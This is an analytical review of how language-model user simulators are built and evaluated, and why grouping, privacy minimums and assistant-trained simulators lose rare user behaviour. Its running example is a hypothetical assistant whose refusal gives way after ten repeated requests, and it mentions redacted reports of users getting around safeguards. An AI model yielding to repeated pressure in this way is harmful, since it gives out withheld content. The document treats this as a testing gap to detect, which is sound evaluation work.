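Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained one model, UserLM-8b, to write user messages without user profiles. Removing near-duplicates from WildChat's English conversations left 384,336, and they trained on 343,951 of these. GPT-4o summarised the user's goal in each conversation in general terms. A conversation with K turns gave K + 1 training examples. In each example, the model sees the goal and the conversation so far and predicts the user's next message, except in the last, where it predicts that the user ends the conversation.

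They measured the result by perplexity on N tokens (words or parts of words) from users who were not in the training data:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | everything before it)).

UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.33, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.33 equally likely tokens. An assistant model of the same size, which Naous and colleagues only instructed to act like a user, scored 21.40. UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied as those of real people, with 94.55% unique words against 94.01%, while GPT-4o's had 74.42% when it played the user.

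As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. It may well be, but the drop alone doesn't show this, because an unrealistically confusing user would also cause one.

UserLM-8b takes only a goal, not a description of a person, so a tester can't ask it for the man with the letter. The tester would have to run many conversations about letters and hope that someone like him appears. Even a perfect copy of WildChat's users would produce each kind of user only at its real prevalence. He is also unlikely to have much influence on UserLM-8b, since training minimises the average prediction error over about a million examples.

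### Sessions as vectors

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes CUE, a method in which one neural network turns a session into a vector and a second turns the vector into written instructions. Given these instructions and eight examples from similar training sessions, any language model can act as the user. The training data contained about 170,000 conversations, many from customer support. Part of the training pushes the vectors of different sessions apart so that they don't all converge on an average user.

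Kantharuban and Mueller created new users by training a diffusion model to turn random noise into vectors that resemble the real ones. They don't claim that each new vector represents a distinct person. Even a real vector describes only one session, so the man would have one vector for the letter and another for the night after he lost his job.

Coverage on airline and retail tasks was measured by how close each real conversation was to the nearest simulated one, and how close each simulated conversation was to the nearest real one. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the simulator, CUE scored 0.83, no profile scored 0.64, and Zhu and colleagues' profiles scored 0.55. Surprisingly, these profiles of real people covered less than no profile did, though they covered more when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was the simulator (0.47 against 0.36). The comparison with CUE isn't quite fair to them, because they came only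 from WildChat, while CUE had also learned from customer-support conversations. With a smaller simulator, CUE scored 0.63, barely ahead of UserLM-8b at 0.62.

### What a summary of many sessions leaves out

Modelling users individually keeps an unusual person from being merged into a group. Li and colleagues kept all 189 real profiles, and Zhu and colleagues could write a profile from a single conversation, whereas GroupPersona merges any group with fewer than three members. But a test may still leave out the unusual person's profile. If a test draws 500 of the 7,275 WildChat profiles at random, each has about a 7% chance of being included.

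Rare behaviour is harder to preserve. Suppose the log contains 40 of the man's sessions. In 39 of them he writes four messages about letters or spreadsheets. In the other, on the night after he lost his job, he writes 60. His median is still four messages per session, and his average rises to 5.4. A simulator given this average will make him slightly more talkative in every session and won't reproduce the one night when he was desperate.

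Some prompts exclude one-time crises by design, because such crises are neither recurring nor stable. One in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) asks for "only concrete recurring preferences, irritations, or things I keep siding with". The profile in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) contains tendencies that are "relatively stable across conversations". This is sensible if the aim is to imitate someone on an ordinary day.

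There is some evidence that averaging across sessions loses information. When Zhu and colleagues gave the simulator a user profile, its match rate for technical knowledge in conversations about technology fell from 99% to 89%. They explain that a profile describes a user's average behaviour, so the simulator can show more expertise than the user did in a particular conversation.

Mehri and colleagues studied 147 people who had at least two conversations each. A description of someone's behaviour in one conversation helped to simulate that person in another, but only modestly more than a description of a random stranger did. A description taken from the target conversation itself worked much better. That advantage is partly unfair, because the description can include details of what the simulator has to reproduce, but it also suggests that people behave quite differently from one occasion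 to the next.

Developers could therefore write one profile per session, as Mehri and colleagues do. The bad night would then have its own profile, but that profile would lack the man's ordinary habits, as any separate crisis profile would.

### Identity as a changing state

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than bad summaries. They see identity as a state that a situation brings out rather than a permanent attribute. The same man may be a jobseeker in the afternoon and a father at dinner, with different norms in each role. A fixed profile doesn't represent this change, so the language model has to infer it.

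They make the argument precise by removing a person's average behaviour and the average effect of the context. What remains is the person's particular response to context c:

R = m(λ, c) + Δ.

Here λ is the person's mix of identities, m(λ, c) is how people with that mix typically respond, and Δ is the part that is unique to this person. A simulator with a fixed profile can base its output only on the profile, the context and random noise. Now assume that the profile contains no information about Δ beyond the person's identity and demographics, and that the context in which the person appears doesn't reveal any either. It follows that the simulator's own R cannot correlate with Δ, however large the model. If a little information does leak in, the covariance is at most

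4M² · √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where M is a limit on the size of the responses, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much the profile and the context reveal about Δ.

Harry and Feng also looked at personality scores for 1,667 Reddit users with three posts each. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real scores, but 91% in simulations with fixed profiles, or 80% if the prompt also mentioned the context. So the simulated people were far too consistent, although the other 99% of the real variation includes measurement noise as well as changes in behaviour.

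The proof depends heavily on what it assumes a profile contains. A fixed profile can still describe how someone changes, for example "curt about letters, but writes for hours at night after a setback". Harry and Feng acknowledge that a profile made from a person's own responses across contexts would break the assumption. Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do build their profiles from people's own sessions, so the proof doesn't straightforwardly apply to those profiles. But a summary that keeps only medians and recurring habits loses most of the information that could have made it an exception. The argument is therefore stronger against averaging over situations than against written profiles in general.

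Harry and Feng's alternative first selects an identity to suit the situation and then has the model act it out. This lowered the share of variation between people to 28.5%, which is closer to reality, but its correlation with Δ was 0.004, compared with 0.026 and 0.025 for the two fixed-profile versions. None of the three therefore captured much that was unique to a person. Harry and Feng also tried to reproduce a survey about advertisements for clinical trials. Their design got the direction of two out of six effects right, fewer than the three expected from guessing. A fixed profile got five right, but none when one sentence was added to the prompt.

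*HumanLM* (2026) offers some support for modelling users' states. It trains a simulator to write down the user's current beliefs and emotions before each reply. In a study with 111 participants, the simulator's replies scored highest of the methods compared on similarity to what the participants themselves would say.

### How one bad assistant becomes a permanent trait

A profile can record a user's reaction to the assistant's mistakes as a personality trait. Suppose the old assistant got a user's job title wrong three times and he ended the conversation furious. A language model that reads the log may describe him as "easily frustrated". Because of that profile, the simulated user gets angry even when the developer tests a better assistant that makes no mistakes.

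In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) call this look-ahead bias, because the label depends on what the old assistant did later in the conversation. They illustrate it with a shop assistant that recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good product 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase and half of the simulated customers have the label "buys". If a new assistant always recommends the good product, real customers would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated ones would still buy 50% of the time, so the test would miss the improvement.

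Tennenholtz and colleagues also measured the bias by training simulators on conversations between people and nine shopping assistants with different styles, then testing them with four assistants that were not in the training data. With one very terse assistant among the four, real users showed negative sentiment 11.9% of the time. A simulator trained in the standard way, with labels taken from complete conversations, showed it 26.8% of the time and wrote more than twice as many words per message as real users. Errors also grew with conversation length. Across the four assistants, the variance in total word count was 1.76 times the real variance after two turns and 7.19 times after six or more.

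The same mistake could affect Li and colleagues' profiles. If a programmer objected to a quarter of the replies, that rate partly reflects how often the old assistant was wrong. Li and colleagues do instruct the simulator to react to the latest reply, which may help. Grouping users doesn't avoid the problem either, because GroupPersona also takes labels such as "low persistence" from complete conversations.

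One remedy Tennenholtz and colleagues propose is to limit the profile to things that were true before the conversation, such as low patience, and rules for how the user reacts. Another is to have the simulator re-estimate the user's mood at every turn from only the conversation so far. They also gave some simulators the assistant's instructions during training, which let the simulators learn how users respond to different styles. A simulator that estimated the mood and was given the instructions showed negative sentiment 12.2% of the time with the terse assistant, almost the same rate as real users.

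With these remedies, a tester can no longer guarantee that a simulated user will become frustrated, because a good assistant may prevent it. This matters for rare crises. The man's profile can safely include the loss of his job, because it happened before the conversation began. If the old assistant's replies made his despair worse, the profile should not include how desperate he became.

### Data, cost and privacy

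Grouping requires less information from the log, and GroupPersona used only 1,000 training conversations per corpus and no user identifiers. Building a profile from several sessions requires linking them to one person, which can be unreliable. Naous and colleagues identified WildChat users by country and a scrambled form of their internet address, which several people in a household or office may share. Training a model can take far more data. UserLM-8b was trained on 344,000 conversations, although Mehri and colleagues trained UserRepGen-4B on only 3,200.

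Individual profiles also take more work to write. Zhu and colleagues needed 7,275, while GroupPersona needed about 100 per corpus, though it also required labelling every conversation first. Training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors, which most companies can afford, and the trained model needs only a goal for each new conversation. GroupPersona's comparison with individual profiles suggests that the extra work of writing them doesn't guarantee a more realistic population, though the comparison was uneven.

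Privacy is a more serious difference. Mehri and colleagues gave a language model a description of someone's behaviour and asked which of four others described the same person. The model was right 51% of the time with UserRepGen-4B's descriptions and 44% of the time with the full conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Deleting names and topics is therefore not enough to make a profile anonymous. Zhu and colleagues' profiles even quote users' own words.

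A group profile usually reveals less about any one person because it blends several people, although GroupPersona's minimum is three conversations, which could all come from one person. The risk of identifying someone is greatest for the rare users whom individual modelling is meant to preserve, because an accurate description of a very unusual person may fit nobody else.

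## How averaging within a group removes rare behaviour

Within-group averaging replaces the members of a group with one description of what is typical among them, either a number or a few sentences. This group profile protects its members' privacy because it describes what they have in common, but for the same reason it leaves out what only one or two of them do.

### An example with 100 users

Suppose that an assistant refuses a request, and that a developer has put 100 users with similar reactions into one group. Of these, 98 repeat the request once and give up. The other two repeat it 30 times. The mean number of repeats is

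(98 · 1 + 2 · 30) / 100 = 1.58,

so the developer writes a profile of someone who repeats a refused request once or twice. But this assistant has a flaw, and gives way at the tenth repeat. Two per cent of the real group would get an answer that the assistant should have withheld. None of the simulated users would, however many of them the developer runs.

The law of total variance shows how much the profile discards. Write X for a user's number of repeats and G for the user's group. Then

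Var(X) = E[Var(X | G)] + Var(E[X | G]).

The first term on the right is the average variance inside the groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' means. Inside this group the variance is

(98 · 1² + 2 · 30²) / 100 − 1.58² = 16.5,

and nearly all of it comes from the two persistent users. When the developer replaces every member by the mean, this variance disappears. If the log also contains a second group of 100 users who never repeat a refused request, the total is

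8.866 = 8.242 + 0.624.

A simulated population built from the two group means keeps a variance of only 0.624, or 7% of the total. Prevalence-weighted sampling gives the population the right number of users from each group, but it doesn't restore the missing variance, because every user from the first group still gives up after one or two repeats.

The mean is enough to estimate a total cost. If every repeat costs the company one cent, the average member of the group costs 1.58 cents, and the simulated users give the right total. The mean is not enough when a failure occurs only above a threshold. Let f(x) be 1 if a user's number of repeats, x, is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The real failure rate is the average of f over all users, E[f(X)] = 0.02, but the test measures f for the average user, which gives f(1.58) = 0.

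The same mean can occur with a high or a low failure rate. If 58 of 100 users repeated the request twice and the other 42 repeated it once, the mean would still be 1.58 and nobody would reach the tenth repeat. If 15 users repeated it ten times, 8 repeated it once and 77 never repeated it, the mean would also be 1.58, but the assistant would fail with 15% of users.

Adding the standard deviation to the profile, as GroupPersona does for the number of turns and the length of messages, helps only partly, because it describes the spread of the distribution but not its shape. The standard deviation here is 4.06. A developer who drew the number of repeats from a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would get about the right share of users with ten or more repeats, but only by luck. The same curve gives about three users in a million 20 or more repeats, when the real figure is 2 in 100,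 and it gives more than a third of users a negative number of repeats.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language models used to simulate societies tend to act as an "average persona", which can match the typical human response while showing much less variety than people do. Averaging within a group would cause a similar loss of variety even if the language model imitated every profile perfectly.

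### Where GroupPersona loses rare users

GroupPersona doesn't compute a mean number of repeats, because its profiles describe each group in words. But the two persistent users could still disappear at several steps under the settings that Liu and colleagues published.

Rare behaviour can be lost as soon as users are labelled. After a bad reply, a user who retries once or twice has "medium" persistence, and a user who retries at least three times has "high" persistence. The two users would therefore get a different label from the other 98, but the same label as someone who retries three times. A simulator whose "high" users all stop at three retries could match the share of "high" labels exactly, and the assistant that gives way at the tenth repeat would pass the test. The "long" category for message length is also open-ended, and includes both a user whose median message has 21 words and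 one whose median message has 2,000. Rare behaviour is often an extreme form of common behaviour, so it tends to end up in these categories. Mehri and colleagues found a related problem when they compared real and simulated WildChat users. With representations of behaviour simpler than their written descriptions, every simulator looked close to the real users.

The similarity rule then puts the two users in the same group as the others. It requires a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.50, and the two users reach 10/12, or 0.83, if they differ from the rest only in persistence. At that threshold, signatures of six labels can differ in two of them, and signatures of the usual ten or eleven labels can differ in three. A user with ten or eleven labels therefore has to be unusual in at least four recorded ways at once to stay out of a common group. Rare users also can't start a group before more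 common ones do, because GroupPersona always starts the next group from the most common signature that remains.

A stricter rule would separate more users but leave many of them in groups too small to keep. When Liu and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.55, the residual rate on their validation runs rose from 8.9% to 13.7%, and GroupPersona merges these residual groups into larger ones. The divergence from the validation conversations also rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.190. They chose 0.50 because it gave the lowest divergence. Choosing the lowest divergence is a reasonable way to match the population as a whole, but it gives little weight to whether a few rare users keep their own group.

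In the written profile, a behaviour shown by 2% of the members falls far below the 60% required for a root label. The language model that writes the profile reads at most 30 of the 100 conversations, and there is a 49% chance that neither of the persistent users is among them. Even if both are included, two conversations out of 30 is far below the one-third required by the model's prompt.

A rare label can survive in the profile only through the label distributions that the model lists for the three most informative dimensions outside the roots. These can include small shares. For the group of 53 chatters, the example in the prompt is "Long 81%, Medium 11%, Short 8%". A profile of the invented group could similarly include "high" persistence at 2%, if persistence were one of the three dimensions. But a group with four roots has eight other dimensions, so five are left out. In the group of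 chatters, 13% had "high" persistence, but the simulator receives that information only if the model selects persistence as one of the three.

A simulated user with the right profile may still stop too early. The simulator is instructed to end the conversation when it finishes naturally or reaches the group's typical number of turns, which is 6 to 10 in the sample profile that Liu and colleagues print. Someone who repeats a request 30 times must write at least 31 messages, so this instruction alone could prevent the behaviour.

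### Rare users with their own signature

Some rare users do differ from everyone else on four or more labels, and these could form their own group. For them the main obstacle is the minimum size of three conversations. If a signature has a prevalence of 0.001, the number of times it appears among 1,000 training conversations varies by chance:

| Appearances in 1,000 conversations | Probability |
| --- | --- |
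| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

Unless similar conversations fill up the group, there is a 92% chance that it is too small. If it is, GroupPersona merges it into the valid group with the highest average similarity, however low that similarity is. Developers would need about 6,300 conversations for a 95% chance that the rare behaviour appears at least three times.

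Even if a rare group survives these steps, prevalence-weighted sampling can leave it out. If the group accounts for three of 1,000 conversations, each simulated user has a 0.003 probability of being drawn from it. A test with 500 simulated users then has a 22% chance (0.997^500) of including none from the group, and a test with 100 has a 74% chance.

A signature of prevalence 0.001 has about a 6% chance of getting its own group and then appearing in a test of 500 simulated users, compared with a 39% chance of appearing in 500 real conversations drawn at random. The comparison assumes that no similar conversations join the group and that the group's profile describes the behaviour correctly, which the rules for writing profiles don't guarantee. In the few cases where the group survives, it is overrepresented, because three conversations in 1,000 is three times the signature's true prevalence.

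### Minimum sizes in privacy tools

Companies with large logs often use tools that sort conversations into clusters and publish only summaries, which lets staff study the conversations without reading them. The summaries describe what users do, so a developer building a user simulator might well write its profiles from them. Those profiles would lack whatever the tool had removed for privacy.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool at Anthropic. A language model summarises each conversation in one or two sentences. A second model turns each summary into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors. Another language model then reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a name that should reflect "most of the statements". Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic says this keeps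 rare topics, which might be specific to individuals, from being exposed by accident.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the current version, called Anthropic Insights, but gives no figures for the minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), in which outside researchers attacked Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster the tool would remove, but this figure is not Anthropic's. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of whether such summaries leak secrets, uses a minimum of 25. The table shows how rare a behaviour can be before its expected number of conversations falls below each minimum.

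| Tool or test | Minimum conversations | Sample size | Lowest prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CanaryBench* | 25 | 3,000 | 1 in 120 |
| GroupPersona | 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| Clio, if the minimum is 50 | 50 | 250,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Clio, if the minimum is 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last two rows use real sample sizes. Anthropic ran the tool on about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups in 2026, and on a million for part of the original paper. In a sample of a million, a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.001 would appear about 1,000 times, so a minimum of 50 would not remove it. A large log with a high minimum can therefore preserve much rarer behaviour than a small log with a low minimum.

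The behaviour still needs a cluster of its own, and Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If the man with the cover letter loses his job and writes about his despair halfway through a request, the tool might group his conversation with other requests for cover letters, or with other conversations about despair. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, they found that the model sometimes omitted part of a long conversation but typically kept the more harmful requests.

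Anthropic Insights sometimes merges clusters that are too small on their own, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Staff also remove some results by hand. For the three research groups, they redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters they reviewed, and these clusters contained 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Among the results about misuse, they redacted only those that described how users had got around the safeguards. This is sensible for publication, but a developer would need those details to simulate such users.

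Cluster names can also mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic warns that they tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations, partly because the prompt is slightly weighted towards clusters that clearly describe harm. Simulated users based on such a name might all behave like the group's most extreme member, which would help a tester find a failure but make it look far too common.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's safety team switches off this minimum when it uses Clio to look for abuse, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. They still describe Clio as "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A team at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person, and in response Anthropic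 plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" for outside researchers.

### When privacy requires the loss

*Urania* (2025) describes a tool of the same kind with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Google has used it to study what people ask its image generator to do, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Take two logs, x and x′, that differ in a single conversation. For every set E of possible outputs, the tool M must satisfy

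Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that determine how strict the guarantee is. In words, adding or removing one conversation can hardly change what the tool publishes.

This limits how often the tool can report rare behaviour. Assume that it never reports a behaviour that is absent from the log. If one conversation shows the behaviour, the tool can report it with a probability of at most δ. For three conversations, applying the inequality three times gives

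δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, values chosen only for illustration, a behaviour that appeared in three conversations, enough for a group in GroupPersona, would have at most about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being reported. With ten conversations the limit rises to about 13%, and from thirteen on the formula gives more than 1, so it no longer sets a limit. A better algorithm couldn't avoid this, because the guarantee requires hiding any single conversation. The problem may be small for a big company, since even a very rare behaviour can appear more than thirteen times in its logs. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and meeting the guarantee while still reporting most such behaviours is harder.

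### How grouping can preserve rare behaviour

Grouping does not always remove rare behaviour, because averaging loses nothing when everyone in a group behaves the same. In the example of 100 users, a developer could put the two persistent users in their own group. The variance inside both groups would then be zero, and the full 16.5 would lie between them. By the law of total variance, splitting a group into smaller ones either moves variance from inside the groups to between them or leaves both unchanged.

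Fairly fine groups are possible in practice. Mehri and colleagues sorted descriptions of behaviour into 500 groups, each with an average share of 0.2%. They then showed people three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another, and asked which didn't belong. People chose correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The members of a group therefore have something recognisable in common, but the test can't show whether one member in fifty also does something quite different.

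Rare behaviour is much easier to test when it has its own group. The smallest group that Liu and colleagues describe contains five impatient users among 1,000 conversations. Most of them write short messages, and four of the five react to errors by repeating themselves. A tester could easily overlook them in the unsorted log. With a profile for the group, the tester can simulate 500 such users, which is a form of oversampling.

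However, a tester should read the original conversations before concluding that such a small group represents a real kind of user. "One-shot user", the label for someone who leaves after one exchange, is a root of this group, so at least three of the five have it. Yet all five are also labelled as retrying after a bad reply, four of them once or twice and the fifth three or more times, which seems to contradict the first label. A few labelling errors would hardly matter in a group of 500, but they could be the reason a group of five exists.

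Clusters also depend partly on chance. Two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same conversations produce different clusters, so a small cluster may appear in one run and not in the next. Anthropic recommends measuring how common a behaviour is by asking a fixed question about every conversation and counting the answers, and using the clusters only to understand what is in each category. Counting works for rare behaviour that someone has already thought of, so clusters are still useful for noticing the rest.

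Developers can also keep large groups but draw individual members from them. For each simulated user, they would pick one of the 100 real users at random and write a profile from that person's conversation. Each draw has a 2% chance of selecting someone who repeats the request 30 times. The chance of selecting at least one such person is 64% with 50 draws and 95% with 149. The draw has to be random. Shopify also bases its simulated shoppers on real sessions, but it uses the ones closest to the centre of each group, which leaves out the unusual ones.

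This restores variation in the simulator's input, but not necessarily in its behaviour. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a language model predicted where people would first click on a website, either by playing one participant at a time or by answering one prompt for the whole population. Playing individual participants gave results further from the real ones in 96% of the tasks, and the written answers were less varied. Neither method did well. Adding detail to each profile isn't a reliable remedy either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a persona often made the simulated people less diverse, although some combinations of attributes preserved diversity much better than others.

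GroupPersona restores some variation by giving the simulator the opening of a real conversation from the selected group. Two simulated users with the same profile can therefore start with different problems and writing styles. The real opening helped on average, but very unevenly. Removing it raised the behavioural divergence from 0.156 to 0.231 on Reddit-Basic, barely changed it on Reddit-Advanced, and lowered it from 0.148 to 0.129 on Public-Basic.

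Openings can preserve rare behaviour that is visible from the start, such as a strange request, but they preserve less of the behaviour that develops later. All 100 users in the example might begin with the same polite question, so the opening given to the simulator would not distinguish a user who went on to repeat it 30 times from the others.

### Studies that come close to measuring the loss

The constructed examples above prove that averaging can remove a rare behaviour completely, and GroupPersona's settings show where this could happen in a real method. No published study appears to have counted a rare behaviour in a log before and after grouping, so the loss in practice is unmeasured. Developers could lose most rare behaviour, or fairly little if they use large logs and fine-grained groups.

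The closest evidence comes from tests of common categories. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. It assigned 84% correctly in a second set, about 18 harmful or unethical topics, although they suspect that these conversations were of lower quality. Topics in the first set averaged 974 conversations each, or 5% of the total, so the result is weak evidence of how Clio would handle a behaviour that makes up 0.1%.

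*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) assigns real conversations to occupational tasks in two ways, one at a time and as whole clusters from Clio. Both methods gave similar results for many questions, such as how much people in different kinds of occupation use AI. This is good evidence that clusters preserve the shares of broad categories, but those shares could stay almost the same even if every behaviour with a prevalence of 0.001 disappeared.

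*UserArena* compares real and simulated shoppers within each group. For several kinds of behaviour, it compares whole distributions instead of just means, which should reveal some of the variation that averaging removes. But it sorts the amount of information a shopper gathers about a product into four ranges, each holding about a quarter of the real data, so the one shopper in a thousand who gathers the most is in the same range as the rest of the top quarter.

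It would not be very difficult to measure directly how often rare behaviour survives. Researchers could take 9,990 ordinary conversations and add ten in which someone repeats a refused request 30 times. They could then check whether the labels, groups, profiles and simulated conversations still contain this behaviour. *CanaryBench* already does something similar with fake secrets, although there the planted material is supposed to disappear. Without protection, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained such secrets leaked at least one in their summaries. With a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and automatic redaction, none did.

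## How the language model makes simulated users alike

A simulated population can lose rare behaviour even if every profile is perfect, because a language model still has to act the profiles out. Most simulators run on models trained to be helpful assistants. Such a model tends to make the users it plays more patient, more polite and better informed than their profiles describe, so they become more alike.

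### Why an assistant plays a helpful user

A base model has only learned to predict text, most of it from the web and written by many different people. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further, largely on which replies people prefer. In the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that a base model contains a "mixture of voices" and that the further training suppresses much of this variety.

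A common form of this training rewards the replies that raters like and penalises the model for moving far from the base model. If the base model gives a reply y the probability p₀(y), and r(y) is the reward, the best possible result under this rule is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 10% of the base model's messages are blunt, and that the reward makes polite messages 20 times as likely relative to blunt ones. The share of blunt messages then falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 20), or about 0.6%. If they had made up one message in a thousand, they would now make up one in 20,000.

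The training rewards what the model writes as an assistant, not what it writes when it plays a user, so the formula doesn't prove that simulated users will be too polite. Researchers have to measure whether the habit carries over to the user's role.

### The same tasks with people and with models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, with the same task instructions and the same assistant, GPT-5.2. They compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions, each made up of several simple measures.

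| Dimension | Example of a measure | People | Simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
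| Reaction to errors | Messages that try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human customer wrote only those, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. Messages like "half that", from the man with the letter, make up more than a quarter of what people wrote and almost none of what GPT-4o wrote.

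For each measure, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o scored about 7 out of 100 for short messages. An overall index combines the four dimensions with the assistant's success rate and its ratings from the customers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current ones may do better. But outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

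The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier and were also easier to please. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it overestimated how human the assistant had seemed to people by 55% of the rating scale.

The behavioural difference may come partly from missing information, because a person who plays a customer brings their own habits to the role, while the model has only the instructions. But a good simulator would vary the customers' style as people do where the instructions don't specify it, and these simulators mostly didn't.

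Even the human comparison probably understates how varied customers are. The participants were playing a role, and GPT-5 removed conversations it rated as poor quality. In a trial with 51 conversations, it rejected 15, six of which a researcher considered acceptable. It may have excluded some participants just for being odd. The measures of reactions to errors are also crude, because they count certain words and phrases whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake.

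### Whether simulated people still differ from one another

A simulator could make every user more polite by the same amount and still keep the differences between them. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users differ from one another as real users do. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, including watching and sharing videos, shopping, and writing to customer service. A language model received a user's profile and earlier activity and predicted what the user would do next.

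They then described behaviour by 19 rates, such as how often a user likes or shares something, and compared two distances:

ratio = typical distance within one user's behaviour / typical distance between users.

For example, suppose Anna likes 2% of videos in one month and 6% in the next, and Ben likes 16% and then 20%. Each of them changes by 4 points, and the average distance between a month of Anna's and a month of Ben's is 14 points, so the ratio is 4/14, or 0.29. Suppose a simulator instead gives Anna 50% and 54%, and Ben 55% and 59%. Each still changes by 4 points, but the average distance between Anna's months and Ben's is only 5 points, so the ratio rises to 0.8. At a ratio of 1, two records of the same person would differ as much, on average, as records of two different people.

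Chen and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones. A high ratio can mean that users are more alike or that each user is less consistent. Either way, a simulated user's behaviour is a much weaker guide to who the user is meant to be.

The simulated users were also too active and too cheerful. Real users gave a positive response, such as a like, in fewer than 10% of cases, and two of the simulators overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%. In customer service conversations, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive.

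Qwen3-235B used some of what made each person different, but still produced simulated users who were too similar. Chen and colleagues measured how well it separated actions that users took from actions they didn't take, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with someone else's. Within-group averaging can't explain the similarity, because each simulated user had their own history. However, the main tests limited the input to 32,000 tokens, so some of the information about heavy users never reached the model.

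OmniBehavior is less informative about very rare users. Chen and colleagues chose the 200 users by grouping users with k-means and taking the one nearest to each group's centre. They also deleted interactions flagged as harmful. A type of user who appears once in a thousand could easily be missing from the real data too.

### Different simulators, different speakers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator's error depends on the model that plays the users, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every result. The study tested one assistant, based on GPT-4o, on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customers and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake this difference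 for an improvement in the assistant. Some of the difference may arise because the newer models' training data included the tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries, with about 40 participants in most groups. They chose tasks across six levels of difficulty, so that the assistant's average success with simulated customers was exactly 50%. The calibration error in the table is

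Σ wᵢ · |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|,

where sᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
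| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

A developer relying on the simulated customers would have estimated the first group's average success rate almost exactly and overestimated the second group's by more than 10 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the assistant succeeded on 52.1% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

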